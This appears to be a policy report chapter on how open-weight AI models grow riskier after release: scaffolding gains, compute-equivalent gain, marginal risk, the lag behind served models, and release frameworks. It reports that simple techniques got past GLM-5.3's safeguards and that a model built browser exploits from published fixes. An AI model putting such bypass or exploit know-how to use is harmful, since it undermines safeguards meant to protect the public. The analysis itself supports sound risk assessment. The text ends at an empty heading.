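Some campaigners want the law to apply to the fine-tuned model itself. In *Charity urges for 'zero tolerance' of 'dangerous' AI child sexual abuse*, the Internet Watch Foundation calls for an EU-wide ban on creating, possessing or distributing models fine-tuned to generate child sexual abuse imagery. Such a ban can cover people who never publish their models, and it is relatively easy to define because these models have no legitimate use. A ban would be much harder to define for a model that has become good at virology or at finding software flaws.

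A gate for derivatives works only when somebody tries to publish or sell one. A group that modifies the weights for its own attack has no reason to do either, so no hosting site or regulator would have a derivative to examine. The original developer's test before publication is the only release test that can account for such a group.

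## New scaffolding, tools and cheaper computing after release

People can also make a published model more capable without changing its weights, by improving the software around it or running it with more computing power. These changes are even harder to track than fine-tuning because they produce no new weights to publish, host or test. A commenter on the post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* pointed out that the most capable version of a model does not exist yet when the developer releases it. The post's author largely agreed, but added that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

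### How the same weights can do more

The most direct evidence comes from retesting older open-weight models with newer software. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) did this with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and both gpt-oss models, all released in 2025. They kept the weights fixed and had Claude Opus 5, a newer served model, study records of the older models' failures and rewrite their scaffolding. It had 20 rounds, with up to two new versions in each. No tester could have done this when the older models were released, because Claude Opus 5 did not yet exist.

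HotpotQA questions require a model to combine facts from several encyclopedia articles. With rewritten scaffolding, Qwen3-8B answered more of them correctly on a single attempt than Qwen3-32B, which is four times its size, did with the original scaffolding. Both versions of the scaffolding had the same limits on searches and model calls, so the gain came from organising the work better.

*Retrieval* means fetching outside text and adding it to the prompt. One HotpotQA question depended on knowing who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffolding repeated the question in its second search, and in 128 attempts it never found the article on the producer, George Litto. The new version used that search to look up the name it had just identified. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

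*Tools* let a model act as well as write. On AppWorld, a model writes code to operate simulated apps. With new scaffolding, gpt-oss-120b solved between 89% and 92% of the hard tasks at least once in 128 attempts, up from 83%. The apps did not change, so the gain reflects better use of existing tools.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) comes closer to testing new tools. It ran three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks, first with only a command line and then with scaffolds that added tools for reading, searching and editing files. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with the command line and 1.3 million with one of the richer scaffolds, so it would solve about twice as many tasks with the same number of tokens. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million with every scaffold. The command-line version also stopped any command after 30 seconds, which may explain some of the difference for Kimi K3.

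*More computing at run time* lets a model reason for longer or make more attempts. When Kim and colleagues kept AppWorld's original scaffolding and let gpt-oss-120b reason for longer, the model solved 92% of the hard tasks at least once, as many as with the best new scaffolding. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, gave an older open-weight coding model more attempts at hacking challenges and more steps in each attempt. Both changes raised its scores considerably, although each further increase helped less than the one before.

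Wei and colleagues also tested what an attacker could achieve on a small budget. With eight hours on one H100 processor, which costs about $16 at $2 an hour, they improved the model's results on challenges from a high-school competition by more than 40% relative to the baseline. One of their methods trained the model on its own successes, so some of the gains they studied involved changes to the weights.

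### Compute-equivalent gain

These results are hard to compare, because ten extra points on a law test and ten on a hacking test may represent very different improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit called compute-equivalent gain. It expresses an improvement as the extra training that would have had the same effect:

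1. Take a model that a developer trained with an amount of computing C.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the model's new score.
3. Estimate C′, the training computing that a model without the enhancement would need to reach that score.

Compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

LATS, an agent scaffold, enabled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to score higher on a coding benchmark than GPT-4 did with simple prompting. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much computing to train as GPT-3.5, so LATS improved performance on that benchmark as much as increasing training computing more than tenfold would have.

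The survey used published results and included no new experiments. Most of the enhancements it covered had a gain above 5, and some had one above 20. Any fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, but several methods made the model far more expensive to run.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Run-time cost |
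|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on some benchmarks, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS agent scaffold | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Generating 100 solutions and having a second model pick the best | More than 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |

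Individual figures are unreliable. Researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their method does well. A gain can also be large because extra training barely helps on a benchmark, so an unenhanced model would need an enormous amount of training to catch up. The gain from step-by-step reasoning came out smaller when Davidson and colleagues recalculated it with data on newer models.

The measure also works worst for the most worrying uses. Without scaffolding, a model cannot operate laboratory equipment or move through a network, however much training it has had. There is no C′ to estimate in these cases, so Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many of the agents they described.

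### Whether gains combine

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, and models of its kind become dangerous at the level that 10²⁶ operations would produce. The model has a tenfold margin at release. Two enhancements appear later, one equivalent to multiplying the training compute by 5 and the other by 3. Neither uses up the margin alone, but together they exceed it if their effects multiply, because the combined factor is 15.

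| What people add | Combined gain | Equivalent training | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second enhancement alone | 3 | 3 × 10²⁵ | Below the danger line |
| The first enhancement alone | 5 | 5 × 10²⁵ | Below |
| Both, if the second adds nothing to the first | 5 | 5 × 10²⁵ | Below |
| Both, if the second still adds a factor of 2 | 10 | 10²⁶ | On the line |
| Both, if the gains multiply | 15 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Above |

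A tester who examined each enhancement separately would find the model safe each time. But the two together would reach the safety threshold if the second still added a factor of 2 once the first was in place.

How the gains from several enhancements combine probably varies from task to task. Davidson and colleagues suspect that they usually fall well short of multiplying, because the product of many enhancements would soon become implausibly large. In one case that supports this, the developers of AlphaCode, a coding model, added six enhancements one after another to a version with a billion parameters. Its success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the six steps slightly lowered it. Together, the six had a compute-equivalent gain of a little over 6, whereas six enhancements worth only 2 each would reach 64 if they multiplied.

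In another case, Google researchers fine-tuned a model on scientific papers, then had it answer each question many times and submit the most common answer. On school maths problems, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of 5 from fine-tuning alone and 6 from both methods together. On university science problems, the combination helped much more, with estimated gains of 67 from fine-tuning alone and 2,400 from both. They warn that some of these figures seem implausibly high, but the contrast still suggests that a result on one kind of task is a weak predictor of results on another.

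Eli and Joel, two researchers who worked with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to forecast how quickly such gains would grow. They argued that any assessment of publishing a model's weights, or of losing them to theft, should account for future enhancements, because systems built on those weights will become more capable over time. They produced very rough growth rates but concluded that the available data was insufficient. They described their write-up as unfinished, with a lot of guesswork and a central concept, the "average task", that was ill-defined.

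For further work, they prioritized finding out how well enhancements combine and testing them directly on tasks relevant to dangerous abilities. Wei and colleagues have since done some of this for hacking. But a developer still has no reliable forecast of how much more capable the same weights will be in three years.

### Cheaper computing brings in more users

Several of these methods make a model ten to two hundred times as expensive to run, so at first only well-funded groups may be able to use them on a large scale. As costs fall, more people can afford them.

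Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured this trend for the research group Epoch AI. Across five benchmarks in maths, science and games, the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents. The decline was steepest just after a model first reached a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Other estimates vary with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of a 24.5-fold annual fall on one set of maths problems and a 3.2-fold fall on a harder set.

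The figure of 13 overstates how quickly any one published model becomes cheaper to run. Roodman and Bye compared whichever models were cheapest at each date, and these were often new ones. Someone who keeps using the same weights benefits only from cheaper hardware and from software that runs the model more efficiently. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) estimates that the processors used for machine learning have doubled in performance per dollar about every two years. Hardware that calculates with less precise numbers has brought a further gain of up to tenfold.

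Suppose a scaffold makes a model 100 times as expensive to run. If costs halve every two years, it will take about 13 years for the cost of running the model with the scaffold to fall to today's cost without it. If costs fall 13-fold each year, it will take less than two years. The real rate for fixed weights is probably somewhere between these two.

People can keep a released model indefinitely and run it for less as hardware improves. Even at the slower rate, a search for software flaws that costs $1 million today would cost $250,000 in four years from hardware improvements alone, and more criminal groups can afford that. A test before release can show what the model could do with a stated computing budget, but the number of people who can afford that much computing keeps growing. People may also switch to newer models that are cheaper still. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient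 updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a home graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less.

### Leaving a margin at the gate

The safety margin that a developer leaves for later fine-tuning can also cover later enhancements. Davidson and colleagues recommend such a margin in addition to testing with the best enhancements available. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts, and a danger threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks.

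The margin only needs to cover enhancements that testers haven't already used. If the testers in the example above had applied the fivefold enhancement before release, they would have seen a model at half the danger level and known that a further factor of 2 would bring it to that level. Some evidence suggests that developers can find most of the gains available from today's scaffolding. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent scaffolds, found that the scores AI companies report for their own models on coding tasks are 2–4% higher than the best results with open-source scaffolds. It also found that simple scaffolds did nearly as well as complicated ones, so a thorough search may not be very expensive.

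It is much harder to decide how large a margin to leave for enhancements that do not exist yet. The formula is simple:

largest model to publish = danger line / expected combined gain

If the danger line is 10²⁶ operations, a developer that expects only one further fivefold gain could publish a model trained with up to 2 × 10²⁵. A developer that expects two fivefold and two threefold gains that multiply together would have to stop at about 4 × 10²³, which is 45 times less training computing. Current evidence doesn't rule out either assumption. The stricter limit would mean losing many of the benefits of open weights, and the gains it guards against might never happen.

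Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer could leave a smaller safety margin if it monitors how people use the model and can stop risky enhancements. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither, so it needs the full margin from the start.

### Do the gains level off?

A modest margin would be enough if better scaffolding soon stopped improving a fixed model's performance. Some recent results suggest that it does. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that the performance of a single version of its model held up well across eight scaffold configurations. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found that scaffolding mainly changed the cost of running its models rather than their scores. The survey of agent scaffolds collected results for GPT-4o, released in 2024, that ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. Results for Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only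 from 73.2% to 77.6%.

These comparisons involve scaffolds from about the same time. They show that the choice among today's scaffolds matters less than it used to, but not what somebody will invent later.

Kim and colleagues provide better evidence because they searched for improvements and counted how many tasks the model could solve at all. On the hard HotpotQA questions, none of the 40 scaffolds from one search brought Qwen3-8B up to the level of Qwen3-32B. Scaffolding from a new search focused on hard questions raised the smaller model's single-attempt success rate from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost equal to the larger model's. But the share of questions it solved at least once in 128 attempts stayed at 73.2%, compared with 78% for the larger model, so the new scaffolding had made it more reliable on questions it could already sometimes answer.

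A test on Chinese criminal law gave a similar result. New scaffolding raised gpt-oss-20b's success rate on a single attempt by 25 percentage points, but most of that gain came from cases that the model had already solved at least once in 64 attempts. With the new scaffolding, the model solved seven cases that it had never solved before and failed four that it had previously solved.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that some tasks stay beyond a model however much computing it uses at run time, and become possible only after further training. If the dangerous tasks are like this, later scaffolding and cheaper processors may add little risk, and fine-tuning would be the larger worry.

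Greater reliability can still be dangerous. It mostly just saves money for an attacker who can retry freely on a private copy of a program. But Wei and colleagues point out that some targets change after each attempt, such as a login page that locks the account, so the attacker may get only one try. A scaffold that turns an occasional success into a regular one could then make an impractical attack practical, even if it doesn't let the model solve any new tasks.

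The George Litto question also shows that the list can grow. The model went from no correct answers in 128 attempts to 122 because the new scaffolding found a missing fact. Kim and colleagues suggest that scaffolding can help more when a model can interact with its surroundings and collect information, as hacking agents do. But they tested trivia, law, medicine, chemistry and everyday apps, so the same limits may not hold for attacks.

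### Can weak models benefit?

Better software may not help a model that is too weak. Davidson and colleagues report that step-by-step prompting usually helped larger models more, and that small models struggled to learn to use tools. On a chemistry task in Kim and colleagues' study, gpt-oss-20b failed 68 of 100 problems on every one of 64 attempts, even with the improved scaffolding.

More recent results often show the opposite pattern among fairly capable models. Qwen3-8B overtook a model four times its size on single attempts. GPT-4o's results varied far more with the scaffold than those of its stronger successors, and in the *AI4AI* experiments GPT-5.4-mini gained more than a stronger model. Weaker models have more room to improve, provided they can follow the scaffold's instructions. A low score alone is therefore poor evidence that a model will stay harmless.

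Scaffolds also don't automatically transfer to new tasks. Kim and colleagues optimised scaffolding on three classification tasks, then applied it to three new ones. Given 64 attempts, gpt-oss-20b solved between 6 and 11 percentage points fewer of the new problems than with the original scaffolding. One cause was a rule allowing several answers, which suited the legal cases but not a set of banking enquiries with a single correct answer. An attacker would probably have to adapt a general scaffold to the job, although an AI model can now do much of that work.

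Testers could learn more about a model's future abilities from why it fails than from its score. A model that fails because it lacks a document, mishandles a tool or stops too early has a problem that later software may fix, and many of gpt-oss's failures in OpenAI's hacking tests were of this kind. Better scaffolding is less likely to help a model that has all the information it needs and still fails in hundreds of varied attempts, though someone could still train it further.

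## How rival models and defences change the risk of fixed weights

The risk from a published model can change even if nobody touches its weights or the software around them. Another developer may publish a stronger model, which gives attackers less reason to use the old one, or software makers may fix the flaws that the old model could exploit. Tse and colleagues point out that the same model can fall above or below a danger threshold depending on how well society can withstand the harm at the time of release.

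### Marginal and absolute risk

Let H(S) be the harm to expect in a year when attackers can use a set of models S, along with ordinary tools such as search engines. For a model m:

- *Absolute risk* is H(m alone) − H(no models). It doesn't depend on which other models exist.
- *Marginal risk* is H(S with m) − H(S without m), where S contains every other model that attackers can use.

Suppose attackers can do 10 units of harm a year with model A. Another developer then publishes model B, which can do everything A can and more. Attackers can do 30 units of harm a year with B. Later, better defences halve the harm they can do with either model.

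| Units of harm a year | Only A is public | A and B are public | Defences improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk of A | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Marginal risk of A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total expected harm | 10 | 30 | 15 |

When model B appears, model A's marginal risk falls to zero because an attacker without A could use B instead. A's absolute risk stays the same, and the total harm triples. A's absolute risk could rise while its marginal risk fell if new scaffolding made A more capable but B remained better at everything.

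In July 2026, the UK AISI / CAISI evaluation found Kimi K3 more capable at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, until then the leading open-weight model in that field. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3 reached 54% in August. Once GLM-5.3 was available, K3 had much less to offer an attacker who wanted to exploit browser flaws, even though its own capabilities had not changed.

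The result also depends on which alternatives testers count. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) gives two possible baselines, closed models and pre-existing technologies. A served model is an imperfect substitute for an open-weight one because its provider can block dangerous requests. To measure the most the US models could do, UK AISI and CAISI switched off their safeguards, which ordinary users can't switch off. The comparison therefore measures how far K3's abilities trailed those of the US models, but K3 may have added more to what an attacker could use than the scores suggest.

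Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic, which published the results, competes with Z.AI, but the finding fits what other testers have seen in open-weight models. A provider can also withdraw a model it serves or tighten its filters, and the marginal risk of a comparable open-weight model may then rise again.

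Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea of marginal risk into a procedure. An assessor specifies the threat, estimates the existing risk and defences without open-weight models, and looks for evidence of the risk that the weights would add. The assessor also judges how hard it would be to defend against that added risk and states the remaining uncertainties. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could use AI too. They found considerable marginal risk in fake sexual images of real people, where defence seemed hard. The conclusion about software flaws predates models that can build a working attack by themselves, so it needs rechecking. The procedure leaves out the benefits of publishing weights, so it can't settle a release decision on its own.

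### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind served models in cyberattacks. For each leading open-weight model, it looked for an older served model with similar results and counted the months between their releases.

On AISI's 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it.

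AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. On those networks, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model in cyber at release. V4-Pro was therefore further behind on long attacks than the range of 4 to 7 months suggests.

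The open-weight models were also cheaper to run at their developers' advertised prices.

| Cost | Served model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One network run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One narrow task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One narrow task that both models always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

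An attacker could make about 70 network runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. A less capable model may therefore still appeal to an attacker who can tolerate frequent failures, although repeated attempts won't help with a step that the model can never complete.

AISI made little effort to get better performance from the open-weight models, so a determined attacker might find the lag shorter. AISI also cautioned that its result didn't show whether open-weight models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two served models that had made unusually large advances in April 2026.

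In July, Kimi K3 did not match the best served models. It got further in "The Last Ones" than GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average, but it completed the attack only once, while the two best served models had done so in six and seven of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, the leading US models averaged 76.2%, more than twice K3's score. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did better on general tests than on these. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude's replies, the training data would have included few examples of advanced hacking from Claude, because Anthropic's classifiers block such requests. In that case, a provider's filters would also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open-weight models. But this account of K3's training data is speculative, and a developer can also teach a model hacking without copying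 another model, as Z.AI says it did.

GLM-5.3 came closer to the April models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, which combines several tests. GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157, and the April models GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored 162 and 165. On this basis, Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind. The best served models had reached 171 by then.

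The estimated lag in general ability is shorter. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December.

| Date of estimate | Open-weight models | Abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Leading models since January | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
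| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

The two cyber estimates differ less than they appear to. Mantell and Stewart count back from October, while AISI counts back from the open-weight model's release. GLM-5.3's weights were due in late August, and its score lies between those of models from March and April. AISI's method would therefore give a lag of roughly four to six months, within the range it found in July. A lag counted from the present day grows by a month every month until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

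The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was comparable in cyber to Opus 4.6, released in February, but overall only to GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Epoch AI's figures, by contrast, show a longer lag in cyber than in general ability. Some of Epoch's cyber scores come from only a few tests, so a difference of a month or two between estimates means little.

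### The lag as preparation time

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. While only served models have a new ability, defenders can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers can download a similar model without safeguards. Anthropic tried to create this preparation time in April 2026 by giving Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks by itself, appeared about four months after Mythos Preview.

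Finding a flaw is only part of the work. Someone has to write a fix, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. The period of exposure is roughly

time defenders need − lag

If the lag is five months, a company that needs three months to find and fix its flaws finishes with two months to spare. A hospital that needs two years to replace old equipment remains exposed for 19 months. Defenders can use the lag only if they have access to the served model and its safeguards don't block their requests. Safeguards blocked Hugging Face's requests in July.

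When open-weight models trail closed ones by a steady interval, defenders get about the same warning before each new generation, but the abilities available to everyone keep rising. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the gap has broadly held. Anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. In AISI's hacking tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest one.

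### Small steps past a danger line

Under a rule based on marginal risk, every release in a series can be approved even as the total risk grows too large. Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 60, the best open-weight model scores 50, and developers may publish a new model if it scores no more than 3 points above the best one already available. The next four releases score 53, 56, 59 and 62. Each is allowed under the rule, but together they add 12 points, and the fourth is above the danger threshold.

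The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends that companies or regulators first set the level of risk they will tolerate. With a fixed limit of 60, the fourth release would fail even though it adds no more risk than the others did.

The rule in this example goes wrong partly because it counts points instead of harm. If harm jumps at 60 points, the fourth release has a large marginal risk, and a tester who knew about the jump would reject it. In practice, testers rarely know where such a jump occurs, and Tse and colleagues observe that nobody has yet set out thresholds specifically for open-weight models. If harm rises gradually, no single release stands out, so people can object to the total harm without being able to say which developer should have stopped.

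Because nobody can recall published weights, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If researchers discover after the third release that the danger line was at 55, they can't return the best available score to 53. The mistaken releases would make it easier to approve the next model, since another one scoring 59 would not raise the best available score. An error at one gate can therefore carry over to later gates, including those of developers who tested their own models carefully.

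The best ExploitBench score among these open-weight models more than doubled between June and August. A developer that planned a release in June and compared its model with GLM-5.2 would have found a far more permissive baseline by September, with no change to its own model.

A fixed line also has a drawback. If a rival has already published a model that scores 62, a developer that withholds its own model at 62 prevents little additional harm and gives up the benefits of publishing. The line works best if every developer observes it, or if it stops the first model that would cross it. Tse and colleagues combine the two approaches. They recommend the most intensive testing for models that exceed the best served ones and lighter testing for those well below, but also keep fixed red lines and ask developers to review whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold.

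Better defences can also raise the line. If they raise it from 60 to 65, the fourth release becomes acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly says that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. A developer that relies on this has to predict whether defences will improve as fast as models do, which depends heavily on the kind of attack.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

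On 24 July 2026, a group of companies published an open letter supporting open weights. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft led the effort and that 235 companies signed, including NVIDIA, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signatories argue that open weights let a broad community examine models, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since attackers can breach them and outsiders may be unable to detect their faults.

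Three days later, Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic. He agreed that open weights increase competition and give customers more control. But he doubted that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, he worried that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccine development and supply.

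Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and several of the letter's signatories sell the chips or computing power that people use to run open-weight ones. Amodei wanted mandatory tests of both open and closed models to settle such questions.

The letter combines two benefits that work differently. Outsiders who find a fault in a published model mostly help make later models safer, because nobody can force users to replace their copies. Outsiders can also use the model to find faults in other software, making that software safer for everyone who installs the fix. This second benefit does more to reduce the risk from weights already public, and it is largest in cybersecurity.

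#### Cybersecurity

A software maker can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to millions of computers at once. Every attack that depends on the flaw then fails on those computers, whatever model the attacker uses. The absolute risk of a fixed set of weights can therefore fall as defenders repair the flaws the model can exploit.

But publishing a fix can also help attackers. Developers often make the corrected code public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the correction to work out the original flaw. In a November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an experiment in which Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 this way. Without human input, the model built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. If a Firefox user visited a page the model had built, the page could read files on the user's computer and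 send them to the attacker.

The researchers ran the experiment offline and couldn't repeat it with Chrome, though they think better prompts or a stronger model might succeed. The experiment shows that preparation time offers limited protection. Defenders can use an early lead to repair existing flaws, but every new fix opens a gap between when it is published and when it is installed. Attackers with a capable open-weight model can exploit that gap long after the lead ends. Faster updates would help, although Bogaart and colleagues note that phones and routers have the same weakness.

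Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his argument from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. He had expected more security incidents but no sudden disaster, and he had seen little public evidence of major harm more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures then followed, which some people called "Black October".

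By 30 October, Lambert still largely held his view but had become nervous about it, and he was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period. He points out that an attacker with the Firefox exploit must still get people to visit a malicious page, so the exploit is only one step towards harm. He also sees the strain on security teams as a sign that people are responding.

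The wave of disclosures doesn't clearly support either side. More disclosures could mean that defenders are finding flaws before criminals do, that criminals are finding more flaws, or both. They also don't show which models people used to find the flaws. A better measure would count successful attacks and trace them to particular models, but an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no record with the developer.

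#### Biology

Nobody can send a fix to every human body. A new virus may spread within days, but people have to identify it and then develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the first vaccines were ready in less than a year, but supplying them to the world took much longer.

In the formula above, if defence takes three years and the lag is five months, the exposure lasts 31 months. Halving the lag would add only two and a half months. The five-month figure comes from cyber tests, and AISI warns against generalising from them to other abilities.

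Defenders can take some measures before an attack. Tse and colleagues mention mandatory checks by companies that make DNA to order, which could stop an attacker from buying dangerous sequences. Like software fixes, such checks would lower the absolute risk of weights that are already public. But they depend on laws and companies in many countries, so they are likely to spread more slowly than a browser update.

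Amodei wants tests before release to show whether attackers or defenders gain more. Tests can measure how much a model helps somebody plan an attack or develop a countermeasure, but not how quickly governments will introduce DNA checks or hospitals will replace old equipment. A developer that counts on better defences to keep its published weights safe is therefore relying on a forecast of what other people will do.

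## What rules and company frameworks require before and after publication

Governments and companies have begun to write down what a developer must do before it releases a powerful model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish a safety framework. These rules and frameworks differ in whether they cover open weights, what testing they require, and what they require after release.

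| Regime | Open weights | Tests before release | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework (voluntary) | Covers only these | Worst-case capability | Indirect monitoring, and measures by hosts and others |
| US government review (voluntary) | Excludes them, according to press reports | Leading served models, for 30 days | Nothing for open weights |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Covers them above a computing threshold | The developer chooses and describes its tests | Incident reports |
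| EU AI Act (in force) | Covers them, with the heaviest duties for "systemic risk" | Evaluations, including adversarial testing | Incident reports, and duties for some modifiers |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER (proposed in Congress) | Unclear | Government or independent evaluation | Incident reports and emergency orders under SAFE AI |

The US government used to be more relaxed about open weights. In its 2024 report, NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act, but not yet to restrict publication. The same year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build a "full shutdown" into their models, but the governor vetoed it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the shutdown provision started a debate about open-source development, where a developer cannot shut down other people's copies.

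### Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 deals with open weights in the most detail. Tse and colleagues started from a general framework that Concordia AI had written with Shanghai AI Lab. The general framework handles moderate risks by checking who the users are, filtering requests and replies, and monitoring how people deploy the model. These measures all require users to access the model through the developer. Tse and colleagues went through each stage of risk management and replaced the steps that depend on this control.

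They want developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a model the developer hosts. The threshold depends on where people run the model, who might misuse it, what it makes possible, and how well society can withstand the harm. Publishing the weights worsens the first two, because anyone can run the model anywhere, without the account checks that would reduce some of the risk. The threshold could rise later if outsiders who study the weights help find and fix problems.

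The framework gives no figures, and a developer could apply it in more than one way. Suppose the danger threshold is 70 for a served model and 60 for an open-weight model, and a new open-weight model scores 55 as released and 65 after hostile fine-tuning. The model passes if the developer uses the first score and fails if the developer uses the second. Tse and colleagues lower the threshold for the model as released, partly because outsiders can fine-tune it, but they also call for worst-case tests, which measure the effect of fine-tuning directly. A developer that compared a worst-case score with the fully lowered threshold would count the danger from fine-tuning twice. It would probably do better to use the worst-case score and lower the threshold by a smaller amount, to allow for the lack of monitoring and the wider range of users.

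The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

- *Green:* The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the original model and for likely modifications, including versions without refusals. The developer can publish the weights.
- *Yellow:* The risk is tolerable only with further protections. The developer limits access to vetted researchers or approved users, for example, or serves the model through an API while it evaluates publication.
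- *Red:* The model crosses a fixed red line, such as one for biological weapons. The developer suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again.

A developer can't use refusal training to qualify a model for the green zone, because the standard also applies to versions with that training removed. The yellow zone is harder to interpret, because most of its protections stop working once anyone can download the file, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. A yellow model therefore isn't ready for full publication until something lowers the risk, such as better defences or a safeguard that survives fine-tuning. Waiting alone isn't enough. Tse and colleagues cite the staged release of GLM-5.3 as a good example, but they don't say which zone the model was in before or after the delay. Z.AI made the model and helped to write the framework, so knowing the zones would have helped readers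 judge how strictly the company applies its own rules.

#### What triggers a new test

Tse and colleagues tell developers to retest the affected parts of a model after any material change to:

- the training data
- the methods used after the main training
- the architecture
- the model's use of tools or its abilities as an agent
- the way the developer releases it.

Under the last item, a change in release mode requires a new test, so a developer that has tested a model for its API can't reuse the result when it publishes the weights.

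All of these triggers concern changes the developer makes. They don't cover outsiders fine-tuning the published weights or building a much better scaffold, or a fall in the price of computing, which are the changes most likely to make the original result out of date. A better list would include events outside the company, such as a large jump in a derivative's score on a hacking test or a new attack on the model's safeguards.

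Tse and colleagues ask developers to keep monitoring after publication, although they describe the methods as underdeveloped. A developer can watch for misuse of a comparable hosted model, check derivatives on public sites, and share warnings with other companies. These methods would reveal popular modifications, but probably not private ones.

#### When a published model turns out to be unacceptable

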